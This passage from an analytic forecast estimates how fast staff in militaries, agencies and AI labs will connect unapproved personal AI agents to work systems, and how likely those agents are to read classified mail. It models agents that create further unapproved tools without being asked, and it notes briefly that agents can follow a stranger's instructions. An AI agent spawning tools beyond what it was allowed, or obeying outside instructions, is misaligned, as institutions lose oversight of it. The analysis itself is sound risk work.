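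The most direct figure on agents, and the least clear, comes from Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026), which reported in February that 29% of employees had used unsanctioned agents for work. If that were true of ministries, more than a tenth of their staff would have used such agents before most people had heard of OpenClaw. But the figure is based on a Microsoft-commissioned survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals, who can describe their own habits or guess at their colleagues' but are not a sample of office staff. Many people also call a chatbot an agent, so the figure may include chatbot use.

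#### Official agents and the demand for personal ones

An official agent should reduce the demand for personal ones, and the Pentagon has offered the largest test so far. On 10 March, Google's *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) announced a tool for building agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) quotes an official who said on 23 April that staff had built 100,000 agents "two weeks later". He may have been counting from a later release, because Google had announced the tool six weeks earlier. By the summer, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (2026) was reporting hundreds of thousands of agents.

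Even if a different person built each of the first 100,000 agents, only about 3% of the department's staff had built one. Leaders had already promoted the site heavily, and the official told DefenseScoop they were "cattle-driving" everything into it. The official also pointed out that many of the department's people are mechanics who don't sit at a computer all day. A tenth of the staff is therefore a high threshold for a tool that people must find, install and keep quiet about.

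Officials' counts of GenAI.mil users conflict. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a deputy under secretary who said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the site, about 500,000 of them almost every day. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher figure from a top official. The two officials must have been counting differently. The 500,000 figure is more useful than either total because it implies that about one in six staff now uses an approved tool almost every day.

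That habit probably reduces the demand for outside chatbots, and something similar happened to ChatGPT at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues found that by June Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's staff generated with the two products. Staff can evidently abandon an old tool almost completely when a better one is free, unlimited and encouraged. But Codex can access their files and systems, whereas the agent on GenAI.mil cannot open staff's inboxes, according to the official who complained about it in September. Staff who use GenAI.mil therefore still have the main reason to install a personal agent.

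#### Forecasts

No one appears to have published a forecast for unapproved agents in government, but Gartner, a research firm, has made related predictions. It predicted that the share of employees who acquire, modify or create technology outside IT's view would rise from 41% in 2022 to 75% by 2027, according to a press report that Canale and Soulis cite. It also expects a third of business software to include agents by 2028, and companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. The first prediction covers every kind of tool, including spreadsheet macros. The others concern software that employers buy, though cancelled projects could leave staff who still need an agent without an official one.

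### Agents that make more tools

A count of the people who have agents may understate the problem, because an agent can write a script, schedule a task or install a connector that nobody approved. Some of these tools call an AI model and can make more tools. Canale and Soulis built a simple model of this process in November 2026.

They begin with ordinary shadow IT. Each month, every person who uses unapproved tools adopts κ new ones, and the institution retires a share δ of the existing stock, either by finding the tools or because staff abandon them. In an institution of *N* people, the stock rises and then levels off at κ*N*/δ. Agents change the equation to

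*X*(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) × *X*(this month) + ρ*A*

Here *X* is the stock of unapproved tools and *A* is the number of people using unapproved agents, each of whom makes ρ new tools a month. A share φ of the tools are themselves agents, and each of those makes σ new tools a month without a person asking. If σφ is greater than the retirement rate δ, agents make tools faster than the institution retires them, and the stock grows without limit.

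Suppose an institution has 1,000 unapproved tools. One in five is an agent (φ = 0.2), and each agent makes a new tool every two months (σ = 0.5). Together the agents add 100 tools a month, or 10% of the stock (σφ = 0.10). If the institution retires 5% of the stock each month, it removes only 50 tools, so the stock grows by 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months, even if staff add nothing themselves. If it retires 15%, it removes 150 tools, enough that the stock would die out without new tools from staff. With every employee using an agent and making one tool every two months (ρ = 0.5), the stock settles at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10), or 10 tools per employee. That is ten times the level in Canale and Soulis's ordinary case, so faster retirement stops the runaway growth but does not return the stock to its ordinary level.

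All these numbers are illustrative. The values of δ and ρ, and the σφ of 0.10 that they imply, come from Canale and Soulis, but the split between σ and φ is invented. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ and don't claim that any organisation is above the threshold. Growth is unlimited only because the equation leaves out the limits of a real institution, where people would run out of useful tasks, attention or money for computing.

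The model also can't forecast how quickly staff will take up agents, because the rate of uptake is one of its assumptions. In Canale and Soulis's illustration, a tenth of employees use unapproved agents after about one month and 63% after ten months, far faster uptake than the usage data suggest.

It is more useful for comparing institutions. On a ministry laptop that doesn't let staff install programs, an agent has few ways to leave new tools behind, so σ should be close to zero. Engineers at an AI laboratory can run whatever their agents write, so a high σ is more plausible there. Institutions also can't retire tools they haven't found, and Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's estimate that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI.

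### An agent that reads classified material

The procurement officer's agent could not run on a classified network, because it could not reach its model over the internet from there. The Pentagon lets approved commercial models run inside those networks, as it did with Claude. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) reported deals in May but gave no date for when the models would be available. In September, Harper reported plans for the secret and top-secret networks and for the most restricted programmes. An analyst with a good model on the secret network has less reason to copy a secret document elsewhere.

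An unapproved agent is more likely to reach classified material by mistake, when someone puts a secret detail in an ordinary email or chat and a colleague's agent reads it with everything else. This can happen without the sender or the agent's owner knowing.

The chance that at least one personal agent has read classified text depends on how many agents read official mail and how often classified text ends up in ordinary mailboxes by mistake. Suppose 300 people in a large military have such agents, and 1 mailbox in 200 contains something classified. The chance is then 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. Both inputs are invented, and nobody has published the real rate of these mistakes. But if they are even moderately common, the first exposure will come soon after the first few hundred agents, long before a tenth of staff have one.

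### Estimates

The dates below are estimates based on judgement, using the delays, the usage data and the barriers at each kind of institution. They cover institutions in the United States and its close allies, and only agents that the institution has not approved. There is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the actual date falls before the range given, and the same chance that it falls after.

| Event | Militaries | Civilian agencies | AI laboratories |
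|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody, somewhere, connects an agent to non-public information | Almost certainly already | Almost certainly already | Almost certainly already |
| A typical institution of 3,000 staff has at least one such agent | Mid-2026 to end of 2030 | Early 2026 to end of 2028 | Almost certainly already |
| A case becomes public | Early 2027 to end of 2029 | Early 2027 to end of 2028 | Early 2027 to end of 2028 |
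| A tenth of staff at a typical institution have connected one | 2029 at the earliest, and probably not by 2032 | End of 2027 to after 2032 | Late 2026 to end of 2030 |
| An agent reads classified material | Early 2026 to end of 2029 | Early 2026 to end of 2030 | Few hold any; for unreleased research, probably already |

The first row reflects the size of these groups, which together employ millions of people. The share of staff connecting personal agents would have to be extremely low for nobody to have tried. The laboratories are much smaller, but many of their staff build agents for a living.

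For a civilian agency with 3,000 staff, simple arithmetic gives a 53% to 95% chance that at least one personal agent is already connected. Clustering and locked-down computers both lower that, so an even chance seems about right for a typical agency. The estimated range for military commands is later because more of their official mail stays off personal devices.

The predicted dates for a public case are based on how earlier cases became public. At the Pentagon, reporters and inspectors general found most of the breaches, and an inspector general's investigation takes many months. Agents have been popular for less than a year. A leak from a laboratory could become public sooner, since staff there talk to reporters, but an honest engineer may fix the problem and say nothing.

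The tenth is the least certain row. In civilian agencies, staff took up chatbots in large numbers within two years, and many can open work mail in a browser. The middle of that range is about 2029, but there is a substantial chance that it never happens because administrators close off the access. At laboratories, official agents satisfy most of the demand, but restrictions on rival products create new demand. Shortly after the Microsoft study ended, the company announced that it would discontinue most engineers' Claude Code licences and move those engineers to its own tool. Some who preferred Claude Code were probably tempted to pay for it themselves.

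Several observations would change these estimates:

- An agency of 3,000 checks every program with access to its mailboxes and finds no unapproved agent. If the check catches everything and staff act independently, this would rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and the second row should move later.
- The share of personal ChatGPT accounts that use an agent such as Codex passes 5% by mid-2027. The civilian range for a tenth of staff should then move earlier by a year or more.
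- GenAI.mil gains access to staff inboxes, and unapproved use of outside tools falls afterwards. Both military ranges for numbers of agents should move later.
- Chinese authorities publish how many installations of OpenClaw their staff reported. Even a partial count would be the first direct measure of prevalence in any government.
- Governments make their mail servers refuse unregistered software by default. A tenth of staff would then become unlikely at any civilian agency.

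### Two objections

The cases are known mainly because something went wrong, so they could make agents look more likely to spread and do harm than they are. For that reason, the table above does not estimate harm. This bias matters less for speed, because the estimate that somebody has already connected an agent relies on arithmetic and Token Security's findings, not on these cases.

The estimated delay between a rule and its first breach is less reliable, because the median of 15 months leaves out rules with no known breach. If all four recent rules, on OpenClaw and on Google's rival coding agents, were never broken, the median for the 11 cases with usable dates would rise to 21 months. Half the rules would still be broken within two years.

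The selection of cases could also leave out tools that staff never brought in. This is mostly not a concern for personal agents, because staff were already using them in companies by January 2026, and by March Chinese state bodies were ordering employees to declare them.

Agents may also be too different from USB drives and chatbots for the comparison to work. An agent keeps its access, acts while its owner is asleep and can follow a stranger's instructions, so past cases are a poor guide to how much damage one agent could do. They are a better guide to adoption, because in each case staff find a tool that shortens tedious work, and an institution that has been slow to offer its own can't easily see what they do at home.

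The older cases could also overstate how fast staff will connect agents, because institutions usually control the mail server an agent needs. An administrator can refuse access to unregistered software and remove every existing connection on the same day. Institutions could also block USB ports on their own computers, but they had much less control over running watches and private phones. Whether a tenth of civil servants connect agents by 2029 therefore depends more on whether administrators block access than on how much staff want agents.
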